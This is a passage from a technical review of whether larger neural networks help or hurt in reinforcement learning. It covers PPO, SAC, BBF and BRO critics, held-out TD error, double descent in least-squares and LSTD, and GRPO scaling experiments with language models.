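PPO's collapse with a large policy is the clearest case of a difference larger than the noise between runs. On Hopper, three runs of each network would have been enough to detect it. On HalfCheetah, performance dropped by about four standard deviations, and five runs are enough to reliably detect a drop of two.

IMPALA-CNN's lead over Nature-CNN on new CoinRun levels is also hard to attribute to chance. With 2,000 training levels, the lead was about 15 points over five runs, which would be statistically insignificant only if individual runs varied by about 10 points or more. Cobbe and colleagues also trained separate agents on 500 and 16,000 levels, and IMPALA-CNN led in both cases.

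The Procgen experiment on width used three seeds on each of 16 games, or 48 runs per width. That is enough to detect an average difference of about 0.6 standard deviations if the spread is similar across games. The gains were also fairly consistent from game to game, so chance probably doesn't explain the overall advantage of wider networks. Three seeds are still too few to draw conclusions about any one game.

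Hochlehnert and colleagues report results for two language models of different sizes that DeepSeek trained on reasoning examples. Over ten attempts each at AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 28.7% and the 7-billion-parameter model 52.3%, a difference of more than nine standard errors. Noise from answer sampling cannot explain that gap, but the gap reflects the models' earlier training rather than reinforcement learning.

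Smaller effects, such as the gains from larger policies under TRPO and DDPG, could still shrink or reverse with new seeds. Policy size may nonetheless have had an effect in those experiments, because a real effect of one standard deviation would usually go undetected with so few runs.

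## Whether stabilised training lets larger networks win on the same data

The memorisation and optimisation views lead to opposite predictions about the effect of stabilising training without adding data. If a large network does badly because it has too much capacity for its sample, stable updates should not fix this, since the sample is still as small. If the cause is overshooting updates or diverging value targets, stabilising training should let the large network match or perhaps outperform a small one.

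The test is imperfect because most stabilisers also regularise. Weight decay, for example, works much like the L2 penalty that reduced overfitting in CoinRun. If a large network wins after a stabiliser is added, the stabiliser may have helped by reducing overfitting. Checking how well a critic fits its own training data, as with Hussing and colleagues' primed agents, helps to tell overfitting from divergence. Giving small networks the same stabiliser also helps, because then only size differs.

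### Deeper and wider networks under SAC

Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2024), in *A Framework for Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with five seeds. Returns fell as they added layers of 256 units, up to 16 layers, but rose as they widened a two-layer network, up to 2,048 units per layer. Across 25 combinations of width and depth, widening helped at almost every depth.

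The number of weights cannot explain this pattern, because the wide two-layer network has about 4.2 million weights between its hidden layers and did better than the 16-layer network, which has about 1 million. Ota and colleagues also plotted how the critic's loss changes around its trained weights. The surface was nearly bowl-shaped for the wide network and much more rugged for the deep one, which they take as a sign that deep networks are more sensitive to their training settings.

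Ota and colleagues' remedy has three parts. DenseNet connections feed each layer the outputs of all earlier layers. A separate network, OFENet, learns features by predicting the next state, so the agent does not have to learn them from rewards alone. They also run 64 copies of the environment in parallel to supply fresh transitions, because they suspected that large networks overfit an agent's limited experience.

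Because of the third part, the headline comparison can't show whether larger networks win on the same data. The full method collected 1,362 transitions per second and ordinary SAC 44, so the large networks trained on far more data. In a second comparison, every method had the same number of environment steps, 1 million for Hopper and Walker2d and 3 million for the other bodies. The table gives the highest average returns with SAC.

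| Body | Ordinary SAC | Earlier OFENet agent | Full method | Full method without parallel collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3317 | 3512 | 532 | 3453 |
| Walker2d | 3402 | 5237 | 621 | 6385 |
| HalfCheetah | 14116 | 16964 | 14549 | 17943 |
| Ant | 5953 | 8086 | 8508 | 10250 |
| Humanoid | 6093 | 9561 | 1177 | 10720 |

The full method did badly on three of the five bodies because it made only about one update for every 70 transitions. Without parallel collection, the large networks beat ordinary SAC on all five, though only slightly on Hopper. Large networks can therefore do better on the same data, but these agents also had new connections and an extra prediction task, which extracts more information from each transition. The gains were not due to size alone.

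### How the stabilisers work

Later designs rely on four techniques. Layer normalisation rescales the outputs z₁ to zₙ of a layer, separately for each input, to

(zᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean of the n outputs and s is their standard deviation. Outputs of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and so do outputs of 100, 200, 300 and 600. An action unlike anything in the replay buffer therefore cannot produce enormous features, which limits how far the critic can overestimate its value. Hussing and colleagues stopped divergence in a similar way, by fixing the length of the critic's features.

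Residual blocks use the same kind of connection as IMPALA-CNN. In an ordinary deep network, the gradient passes back through every layer. If each layer multiplies it by 0.8, about 3% is left after 16 layers, and if each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows more than 18-fold. A residual connection gives the gradient a route that avoids this repeated scaling.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing its size. Nikishin and colleagues used resets to counter the primacy bias.

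### Wider networks on two hours of Atari

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, asked how to enlarge a value network when transitions are scarce. They used a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows 100,000 steps per game, or roughly two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 a professional human tester. They built their agent, BBF, from SR-SPR, an earlier agent that already used resets and learned to predict its own future features.

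When both agents' networks were widened and training stayed at 100,000 steps, SR-SPR did best at one to two times the standard width and collapsed beyond that. BBF kept improving up to four times the standard width and did about as well at eight. At four times the width, with the 15-layer IMPALA design, BBF reached an interquartile mean of 1.045, compared with 0.631 for SR-SPR. These scores come from 50 and 30 seeds per game, respectively, far more than most studies use.

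The same increase in width therefore hurt one agent and helped the other. This counts against the idea that sample size alone determines how large a network can be supported, but the agents differ in several ways. BBF uses weight decay and stronger resets, which move the convolutional layers 50% of the way towards random values, compared with 20% in SR-SPR.

BBF also changes the value targets, which add up the next n rewards before using the network's own estimate. After each reset, n shrinks from 10 to 3 over 10,000 gradient steps while the discount factor γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997. The network's estimate therefore has a weight of 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, just after a reset and 0.997³, or about 0.99, later. BBF relies less on the network's estimates while they are still poor, without restricting the network's capacity. A slowly moving target network also became critical once the networks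 were large.

In Schwarzer and colleagues' experiments, wider networks had lower TD errors during training in both SR-SPR and BBF, but they earned higher returns only in BBF. The wide SR-SPR networks fit their targets better but played worse, which does not fit easily with the optimisation view and looks like overfitting. Schwarzer and colleagues added weight decay specifically to reduce overfitting. However, TD error can also be low because a network closely matches wrong targets that it generated itself. The paper reports no TD error on held-out transitions for these networks, so the curves do not show which explanation is correct.

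### Critics of up to 26 million parameters

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, did similar work for simulated bodies and robot arms. Their algorithm, BRO, is a version of SAC whose critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as a typical SAC model. The critic consists of residual blocks with layer normalisation after every dense layer. BRO adds weight decay, full resets and a separate exploration policy. After 1 million steps, it had reached more than 80% of maximum performance on 33 of 40 difficult tasks. An earlier version of SAC with standard-sized networks, full resets and 32 updates per step reached that level on 18.

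BRO differs from that agent in many ways, so their tests within BRO are more informative. They trained critics of 0.55 to 26 million parameters with 1 to 15 updates per step, using ten seeds. Performance rose with size up to about 5 million parameters, then levelled off. The largest critic with one update per step did much better than a small critic with 15, in a third of the time. In a separate test, giving BRO a standard-sized critic with everything else unchanged was one of the three most damaging changes they tried.

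They also tested three critic designs on four simulated dog tasks, keeping the rest of the BRO algorithm the same. The plain network has no normalisation, and spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input. All figures except the return are averages over training.

| Critic design | Final return | Average value estimate | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's residual critic | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
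| Residual critic with spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

As in Hussing and colleagues' tests, no true value here can exceed 100, so the plain critic's average estimate of 120,000 is far too high. Its TD error shows that its estimates did not match its own targets either. Layer normalisation seems to have helped here by preventing divergence rather than by reducing overfitting in the critic. The result for spectral normalisation is harder to explain, because that design had the lowest return even though its value estimates were only moderately too high. Nauman and colleagues caution against looking for a single cause.

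Normalisation alone was not enough either. When they put the new critic into ordinary SAC, without BRO's other changes, performance was weak.

If extra capacity caused overfitting, larger critics should need more regularisation, but the evidence is mixed. Nauman and colleagues' largest critic performed almost as well without resets as BRO did with them. However, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that stronger resets helped BBF because larger networks need more regularisation. The two groups used different tasks and reset schedules, which may explain the difference.

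Making BRO's actor larger did not help, and in some cases it may have hurt performance. The benefit of size in these experiments therefore came from enlarging the critic. Someone who holds the memorisation view could still argue that actors have a capacity limit.

SimBa and its successor SimbaV2 (2025) are also designed to scale. SimbaV2 uses hyperspherical normalisation, which keeps vectors at a fixed length. Fu and colleagues used BRO and SimbaV2 to study critic size, and note that earlier work on these designs gained more from width than from depth, as Ota and colleagues had with SAC.

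### Larger critics and held-out TD error

Fu and colleagues measured overfitting directly by running a second copy of the environment with a different seed, letting the current policy act in it and storing the transitions in a separate buffer. The critic never trained on these transitions, so its TD error on them shows how well it predicts values for new experience from the same policy and task.

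They varied the critic's width from 256 to 4,096 units, the batch size from 4 to 4,096 and the update-to-data ratio mainly from 1 to 8. They kept the depth at two residual blocks and the learning rate at 0.0003. They tested combinations of width, batch size and update-to-data ratio on four tasks with humanoid bodies, with at least five seeds per combination, and reused Nauman and colleagues' results for 13 other tasks. The main measurements of TD error come from one task, in which a humanoid robot has to crawl.

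On that task, wider critics had lower TD error on both the training and held-out transitions. Under the memorisation view, held-out error should rise with width while training error falls, but Fu and colleagues saw no sign of this.

Fu and colleagues found overfitting when they increased the batch size. Larger batches lowered the training error at every width. But in critics with 256 or 512 units, the held-out error stopped falling or rose, which they call TD-overfitting. Wider critics could use much larger batches before this happened.

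Their explanation is that a narrow critic must use the same features for many different states, so correcting its estimate for one state shifts its estimates for others. When the target network copies the critic, these side effects enter the next set of targets. The earlier example of two states that share one weight is an extreme case. The gradient's random error falls with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 1,024 has an eighth of the error of a batch of 16. If the targets are poor, a more precise gradient only moves the critic towards them more directly. A wide critic can adjust its estimates more independently, so its targets are better and the added precision helps.

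Fu and colleagues turned this into a rule for the largest useful batch size:

B ≈ a / ( σ^α · (1 + b·N^(−β)) )

where σ is the update-to-data ratio, N is the number of parameters and the other constants are fitted for each task. With their values for a humanoid that has to stand up, the rule gives a batch of about 470 for 1 million parameters and 720 for 10 million at one update per step. At eight updates per step, it gives about 170 and 260. The predictions are off by 49% on average, but precision matters little. Batches 8 to 16 times too large required about 30% more data to reach the same performance.

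Their tests of the learning rate agree with the earlier calculation about wide layers. On the crawling task, the best learning rate fell by roughly half for every tenfold increase in parameters. The default rate worked acceptably at all the sizes they tried, so these regularised critics seem much less fragile than PPO's large policies.

They also estimated how much data D an agent needs to reach a given return:

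D ≈ D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

The constants here differ from those in the batch rule. The formula implies that a larger critic always needs less data, partly because its form only allows the last term to fall as N grows. On the standing task, however, a width of 2,048 did worse than 1,024 when there were few updates per step. The estimates also leave out some instability, because Fu and colleagues removed the drops in return that follow resets and counted the data an agent needed to first reach a return level, even if its performance later fell.

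### The passive critic

Fu and colleagues tested the hypothesised link between small critics and poor targets by training a second, passive critic beside the main one. The passive critic learned to match the main critic's targets on the same replay data, but it did not help compute those targets or guide the actor. They could therefore vary the size of the network that produced the targets separately from the size of the network that fitted them.

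A small critic's lack of capacity to fit its targets does not fully explain its overfitting, because a large passive critic trained on the same targets did only slightly better. With a main critic of 512 units, even a passive critic of 2,048 units had a high held-out error, which sometimes rose during training. With a main critic of 2,048 units, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units matched the targets quite well, and their held-out error fell. The error therefore depended mostly on the network that produced the targets, which is why Fu and colleagues blame poor targets rather than memorisation.

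The main critic also trains the actor, which collects the data, so a wider main critic may have led to both better targets and better transitions. Comparing main critics of different widths doesn't separate these effects. Passive critics that share a main critic have the same data and targets, and among them the wider ones did somewhat better on held-out transitions. This is probably the cleanest evidence available against the idea that extra capacity makes a critic overfit, although it comes from critics with a regularised design.

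Li and colleagues traced poor learning from few transitions to high held-out TD error. Fu and colleagues agree that this error is a useful warning of overfitting, though they note that other researchers have had mixed results with such measurements. If both groups are right, overfitting to a small set of transitions is a real problem, but using a smaller critic is a poor remedy that can make the overfitting worse.

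### Smaller actors and worse data

Shrinking the actor can also make the critic overfit more. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, kept SAC's critics at two layers of 256 units and shrank the actor's layers from 256 units to 128, 32 or 8. The smallest actor had 1% as many weights as the original. Performance fell in every environment as the actor shrank. They measured the critic's overfitting by dividing its TD error on held-out transitions by its TD error on training transitions, and this ratio rose as the actor shrank.

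They suspected that small actors collect worse data and tested this by exchanging data between agents. Regular-sized actors did worse when they trained on data from smaller actors, and the smaller the collecting actor, the worse they did. The smallest actor improved when it trained on data from a regular-sized one, at least in the environments where its small size had hurt most. The effect was weak for agents that learned from images.

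The overfitting ratio needs careful interpretation because the held-out transitions all came from an agent with a regular-sized actor. A critic trained on a tiny actor's data may do badly on them because they cover states that the tiny actor never reached. A high ratio therefore reflects both overfitting and the change in data source. The exchange experiments don't depend on this ratio, and they still point to poor data.

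Agents with small actors also had lower value estimates and less varied actions. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. If the two estimates for an action are 6 and 10, SAC uses 6. Mastikhina and colleagues used the average or the higher estimate instead, which makes untried actions look more attractive. This often recovered much of the lost performance, and on one task a small actor trained this way did better than a regular-sized actor trained with the lower estimate. BRO also uses the average, and going back to the lower estimate was another of the three changes that hurt performance most in Nauman and colleagues' tests.

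Shrinking the actor hurt performance, while enlarging BRO's actor did not help. Both results would make sense if an actor needs a certain size to explore well but gains little from being larger.

### Pruned networks

*Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* used SAC with OFENet, the feature network in Ota and colleagues' remedy, and removed units during training. The networks shrank to as little as 40% of their initial size with only a small loss of performance. Pruning might seem to support the memorisation view, because an agent that performs just as well after losing most of its weights had more capacity than it needed.

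The method multiplies each unit's output by a random switch that is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. Each update changes θ by

−η·(C₁ − C₀ + p)

where C₁ is the expected loss with the unit on, C₀ is the expected loss with it off, p is a penalty for complexity and η is the step size. If a unit reduces the loss by 0.02 and the penalty is 0.05, θ falls. If the unit reduces the loss by 0.10, θ rises. When θ gets close to zero, the program deletes the unit for good.

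The pruned networks also performed better than networks of similar size that had been small from the start. If overfitting depended only on a network's final size, the two kinds should overfit to the same degree. The extra units probably help training find a good solution, even though the finished agent can do without many of them. But the random switches also regularise the network, much as dropout does, so this experiment doesn't separate optimisation from overfitting either. Pruning slightly reduced performance, so it gives no evidence that the removed units were harmful.

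### What would settle the question

Almost all of this evidence concerns a shortage of transitions. Fu and colleagues' held-out transitions come from the same task as the training data, and BBF and BRO were scored in the environments where they trained. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 further Atari games, but they trained a new agent on each, so the result shows that the method transfers to new games without testing whether a trained policy does. A critic can predict values accurately for new transitions on familiar levels and still predict them poorly on unfamiliar ones. The Procgen experiment on width tested new levels, but it used PPO and did not vary the stabilisers.

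A better experiment would stabilise training without restraining the network. For critics, researchers could record transitions from a fixed set of levels and train networks of many widths on them in two ways. Some networks would compute their own targets as usual. The others would learn from one set of fixed targets, such as the observed returns after each action, so they would need no special treatment for moving targets. If wider critics had lower training error but higher error on held-out transitions even with fixed targets, the cause would be excess capacity. If they did worse only when they computed their own targets, the cause would be bootstrapping.

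*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) raises the less drastic possibility of averaging several critics to reduce the variance of their estimates. It says that researchers have largely not explored whether this can offset the loss of sample efficiency in naively enlarged networks.

For policies, experimenters could train PPO on the same levels at every width, choosing each learning rate so that the average KL divergence per update is equal. This would remove the oversized updates that accompanied PPO's collapse on Hopper and HalfCheetah, without weight decay, resets or normalisation. About 16 runs per width would be enough to detect a one-standard-deviation difference in returns on new levels. On the memorisation view, wide policies would still score lower than narrow ones on new levels, despite doing at least as well on the training levels.

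## Whether test performance dips at an intermediate network size

If double descent occurs in reinforcement learning, the memorisation view and the generalisation view could both be right, but for networks of different sizes. Test error would peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit its training data. Experimenters would therefore conclude that extra size hurts if they compared two networks on the way up to the peak, and that it helps if both networks were beyond it.

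The peak does appear in some image classifiers. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) trained convolutional networks of many widths on 50,000 small photographs with 20% label noise, and test error peaked near the threshold. Averaging the predictions of eight runs of a noisier training method reduced the peak. Other experiments show a smaller peak or none. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) found a peak for photographs, but on handwritten digits test accuracy kept rising, from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% in a much larger network. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers no longer expect the peak under common practices such as early stopping, which ends training before the model fully fits its data.

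### Double descent in least-squares regression

Least-squares regression shows the effect in its simplest form. Each of n training samples has p features (input numbers) and one output, which is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². The regression looks for the p weights that give the smallest squared error on the samples. Suppose the features are isotropic, meaning that they are uncorrelated and all vary equally, and let g = p/n be the ratio of parameters to samples. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show that for large n and p the squared error on new inputs, leaving out the noise in the new outputs themselves, approaches

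σ²·g/(1 − g) when g < 1

σ²/(g − 1) + r²·(1 − 1/g) when g > 1

where r² is the sum of the squared true weights. The terms with σ² are the variance, which comes from fitting noise in the training outputs. The term with r² is the bias, the part of the signal that the fit misses on average. The table gives all three quantities in units of σ², for a signal with r² = 5σ².

| Parameters per sample (g) | Variance | Bias | Total error |
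|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Extra parameters increase test error up to the threshold, as expected on the memorisation view, then reduce it sharply just beyond. In this example, the error beyond the threshold is lowest at g ≈ 1.8, then rises slowly towards 5, the error from always predicting zero. Even that lowest value is higher than the error at g = 0.5, so a second descent does not guarantee that the largest model is best.

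Hastie and colleagues also describe a case in which the error can keep falling as the model grows. This can happen when the features are many noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities, because each new feature adds information about those quantities. A game screen may be closer to this case, since thousands of pixels depend on the positions of a few objects.

Because the ratio g also depends on the number of samples, adding data near the threshold can make a model of fixed size worse. A regression with 100 weights has an error of 3.5σ² with 50 samples, where g = 2. The error is about three times as high with 91 samples, where g is about 1.1, and falls to σ² with 200 samples.

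### Why the minimum-norm solution matters

An invented example with two weights shows how the peak in test error can arise. Suppose that both true weights are 1 and the two training samples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The true outputs are 2 and 2.1, but noise raises the second to 2.2. Only the weights (0, 2) fit both samples, so noise of 0.1 in one output has moved each weight by 1. The change is this large because the two inputs differ by only 0.1 in one feature. For a new input (1, −1), the fitted model predicts −2 when the right answer is 0.

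Suppose we add a third feature that has no effect on the true output and happens to be 1 in the first sample and −1 in the second. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the data, including (0, 2, 0), which is no better than before. The minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squares, is about (1.00, 1.05, −0.05). The third feature accounts for almost all of the spurious difference between the outputs. If the third feature of the new input is 1 or −1, the prediction is wrong by at most about 0.1.

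So the extra parameter helps only if training finds a solution with small weights among the many that fit. Hastie and colleagues show that gradient descent does this in linear regression when all the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough. The same implicit regularisation led to the weights (1, 1) in the earlier signal-and-background example. With more features, the fit can spread the same outputs over more weights, so the weights shrink and the variance falls.

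The preference for small weights shrinks the signal as well as the noise. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) points out that minimum-norm solutions can preserve the signal poorly, particularly with isotropic features. In the table, half of the signal is missing at g = 2.

Ridge regression, which adds an L2 penalty on the weights, deals with the noise more directly. With the best penalty, its error on isotropic features is lower than that of the minimum-norm solution at every ratio. In one of Hastie and colleagues' examples, where the model lacks some relevant features, well-tuned ridge regression has its lowest error around g = 1, where the minimum-norm error peaks. An agent trained with weight decay might therefore show no dip at any network size.

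### The peak in value estimation

Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, carried the analysis over to TD learning. In their setting the policy never changes, and the learner only estimates the value of each state. The network has one hidden layer of N units whose random weights stay fixed, so it turns each state s into a list of N random features, φ(s). Training sets only the N output weights, θ. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) calculates them directly from the recorded transitions:

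θ = [ Σ φ(s)·(φ(s) − γ·φ(s′))ᵀ + λI ]⁻¹ · Σ φ(s)·r

The sums run over all transitions, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the L2 penalty. With γ = 0, this is ridge regression on the immediate rewards. With a higher γ, it gives the weights that ordinary TD updates with the same penalty would settle at.

The relevant ratio is N/m, where m is the number of distinct states in the data, because revisiting a state gives another observation of what happens next but no new features. In Taxi, one of the test environments, a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger on a small grid. The data contained 5,000 transitions but only 310 of the game's 356 states. The error peaked near N = 310 rather than near N = 5,000.

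Brellmann and colleagues measured the mean-squared Bellman error, which compares each state's estimated value with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. On the training transitions, this error was close to its minimum at N = m and stayed almost flat in larger networks. Over all states, weighted by how often the policy visits them, the error peaked at N = m and fell again in larger networks. The error in the estimated values behaved similarly.

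Their main theorem describes the limit in which N and m grow together. The error over all states approaches the error that LSTD would have with an idealised, unlimited set of features and an L2 penalty of

λ·m·(1 + δ)/N

plus a second correction, Δ. Both δ and Δ vanish as N/m grows, and Δ accounts for most of the peak. The effective penalty also disappears in that limit, so the chosen λ makes less difference to very large networks. In Taxi with a tiny λ, δ dropped from around 10 million below the threshold to around 10 above it.

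Increasing λ removed the peak. The peak also shrank as the data included more of the states, and it disappeared once the data included all of them. Changing γ from 0 to 0.99 had little effect. This peak therefore looks like ordinary overfitting to the visited states and does not seem to be caused by bootstrapping. The theory matched the experiments closely in all three test environments, which had 356 to 500 states. However, the 30 repetitions in each experiment redrew the random features but reused one recorded path through the environment, so they do not measure how much the peak depends on the data.

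Thomas (2022), in *On the role of overparameterization in off-policy Temporal Difference learning*, found two other reasons why an intermediate size can do badly, and neither requires unseen states. The first is slow training. The speed of gradient descent depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of a matrix built from the features. For random features in ordinary regression, that ratio approaches

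( (1 + √g) / (1 − √g) )²

which is about 34 at g = 0.5, 1,440 at g = 0.9 and 34 again at g = 2. A model near the threshold needs far more steps, so if every model gets the same number, the one near the threshold can end up with the highest error. Early stopping can remove a peak caused by noise and still leave this one.

The second reason is specific to TD learning. Thomas found that when γ was high and the average reward was not too small, the Bellman error peaked just below the threshold even after unlimited training. This differs from Brellmann and colleagues' finding that γ hardly matters, but Thomas studied data from a different policy than the one being evaluated and made stronger assumptions about how the states connect.

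### Assumptions that practical agents break

Both analyses assume random features that never change, which approximates a very wide network whose weights hardly move during training ("lazy training"). Practical agents learn their features, and Hastie and colleagues warn that feature learning could significantly change how a model behaves once it fits its data.

The policy changes too. As an agent becomes more confident, it explores less and visits fewer states, so N/m can rise while the network stays the same size. Thomas derived a stability condition for a simple case in which the learner visits a limited number of state-action pairs equally often. With p parameters and a fixed learning rate η, that number must be at least

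p / (√(2/η) − 1)²

When η = 0.5, this equals p, so a learner with 200 parameters would be stable while it visited 300 pairs but would diverge if it visited only 150. In a small grid world, Thomas confirmed that a stable learning rate could become unstable as the policy became less random.

Agents with a replay buffer also violate Brellmann and colleagues' assumption that the data come from the policy under evaluation. With such data, extra parameters alone do not guarantee that value estimates converge. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* proves convergence in certain cases for a linear model with both a target network and more parameters than it needs, but not for a model with only one of the two.

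It is also unclear what to count as a sample. Game screens rarely repeat exactly, so nearly every transition adds a distinct state, even though neighbouring frames are almost identical. In the Procgen experiment on width, the standard IMPALA-CNN had about 626,000 parameters for 500 levels and 200 million steps, so it was far above the threshold if the samples are levels and far below it if they are transitions. The theory does not determine which count is right for a policy that has to play new levels. In Brellmann and colleagues' experiments, the unvisited states belonged to the same small environment, and each state was represented by a list of 50 random numbers, so the network had little resemblance between states to exploit.

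### Experiments with trained agents

In *In Support of Over-Parametrization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Neal and Mitliagkas (2019) widened the policy and value networks beyond their usual sizes on four OpenAI Gym tasks. Wider networks generally did better. They used the same training settings across widths and acknowledge that this could confound the results, since wider networks can need lower learning rates. In the thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal (2019) concludes that very wide networks need not have high variance in reinforcement learning, but infers this from the returns on these tasks and from direct measurements of variance in supervised learning. In some of the supervised measurements, variance rises at first and then falls as width increases, so good results from very wide networks do not rule out a dip in performance at smaller sizes.

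Berg's master's thesis at Purdue University, *Increasing Policy Network Size Does not Guarantee Better Performance*, comes closest to reporting a dip. Berg tested policies of many widths without further training and found that the variance of their test return had a single peak. Training and test returns dropped near that peak. At other widths, performance mostly rose with width or was already close to the best possible. In one scenario, performance rose up to a certain width and then declined.

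Berg suggests that these results reflect double descent, with some differences from the supervised case. An important difference is that training return also drops. In the regression, a model at the threshold fits its training data perfectly and fails only on new inputs, and Brellmann and colleagues' training error was also near its minimum there. A lower training return points to an optimisation problem. Slow training near the threshold, as in Thomas's analysis, could lower both training and test returns, but so could a learning rate that suits some widths badly. The decline at large widths in the last scenario is the opposite of a second descent.

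Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, claim preliminary evidence of double descent over the course of training. They trained five small networks, with one to three layers of 64 or 128 units, on FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. They used an actor-critic algorithm and 15 runs per network, and tracked the entropy of the policy,

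H = −Σ π(a|s)·ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The entropy of the smaller networks fell almost to zero within 2,000 episodes. The largest network's entropy stayed high for much longer before it declined, and a network with three layers of 64 units had a second rise at around episode 3,500.

Entropy measures how random the agent's choices are, not how good they are. With four possible moves, a policy that picks at random has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and a policy that always walks into the nearest hole has an entropy of 0. Veselý and colleagues interpret low entropy in small networks as a sign that the agent has settled for a local optimum, and in large networks as a sign of a robust solution. They had no held-out test and leave tests on Procgen to future work, so their curves do not establish a second descent in generalisation.

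Their networks may also have been too large to show a dip. FrozenLake's standard maps have 16 or 64 squares, and every network had at least 64 units in its last layer. All five networks would be at or beyond the threshold by Brellmann and colleagues' count.

Earlier experiments on width also show no clear dip, but they could easily have missed one. In the regression, the variance exceeds 3σ² only for g between 0.75 and 1.33, a range over which the number of parameters grows by less than a factor of two. Doubling the channels of IMPALA-CNN multiplies its parameters by 2.3. Two networks that differ by this factor could have g = 0.66 and g = 1.52. The variance is about 1.9σ² at both values, so the experiment would miss the peak between them.

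Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun results are an indirect check, because adding training levels while keeping the network size fixed should also take the network through the threshold. As the number of levels rose, Nature-CNN went from fitting nearly all of its training levels to missing about one in ten, yet its test score rose at each step in the earlier table. This is mild evidence against a large dip in CoinRun, although the steps were wide and the game's rewards have little of the noise that makes the peak tall in regression.

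### An experiment that could find the dip

A convincing test would have to vary width and the number of levels together. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) did the equivalent for classifiers of handwritten digits, varying width from 2 to 10,000 hidden units for several training set sizes. Once the networks fitted their training data, test error fell steadily as width increased, for every training set size.

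Using small generated mazes would limit the computation needed to test for a dip in agents. Experimenters could train policies on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 mazes, using 16 widths with about 25% more parameters at each step. The widths would cover a 28-fold range in parameters, with at least two falling inside a peak like the one in the regression. A coarse search beforehand would find the widths at which the training score first reaches its maximum. Each width would need its own learning rate, chosen by training return so that the test mazes don't influence it. With 16 seeds per combination, the design requires 1,024 runs before any tuning. Flipping the signs of some training rewards, as in Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues' mazes, would add noise and make a peak easier to see.

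Double descent predicts that the test return will dip while the training return stays high, and that the dip will move to wider networks as the number of mazes grows. More weight decay should shrink the dip. If the training return also dips, and the dip moves with the learning rate but not with the number of mazes, unstable optimisation is the more likely cause. A dip due to chance should disappear when the experimenters repeat the affected widths with new seeds.

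## Whether larger language models overfit when trained on few problems

Most of the agents discussed so far started from random weights and learned everything from their training levels or transitions. A language model starts reinforcement learning after being pretrained to predict the next token (a short piece of text) across trillions of tokens. It can often solve some of its training problems already, so it has less left to learn and might need fewer problems. But a model with billions of parameters also has ample capacity to memorise a few hundred answers. It isn't obvious that results from CoinRun or Atari carry over to language models.

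### How GRPO learns from graded answers

In RLVR, the policy's actions are tokens and an episode is one complete answer. In mathematics, the answer earns a reward of 1 if its final result matches the recorded solution and 0 if it doesn't. Most of the studies below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem takes the place of a critic's estimate. The advantage of answer i is

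Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token gets its answer's advantage, so the update favours all the tokens in the two correct answers, including any bad steps. GRPO clips the probability ratio as PPO does, and many versions add a penalty for KL divergence from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

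If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. A training set can therefore contain far fewer useful problems than its size suggests. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that only 12.2% of about 78,000 open-source mathematics problems were in the useful range of difficulty for its model. Training on only the 862 or so useful problems in a representative sample of about 7,000 gave higher average accuracy than training on the whole sample. The useful range depends on the model, so the same training set may contain different useful problems for models of different sizes.

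### Larger models on the same problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on model size in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 500 held-out problems from the same source. They repeated each configuration three times. Base models had only been pretrained, and instruct models had also been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that each model solved after reinforcement learning.

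| Parameters (billions) | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| 1.5 | 11.6 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 21.6 |
| 7 | 33.8 | 38.0 |
| 14 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| 32 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
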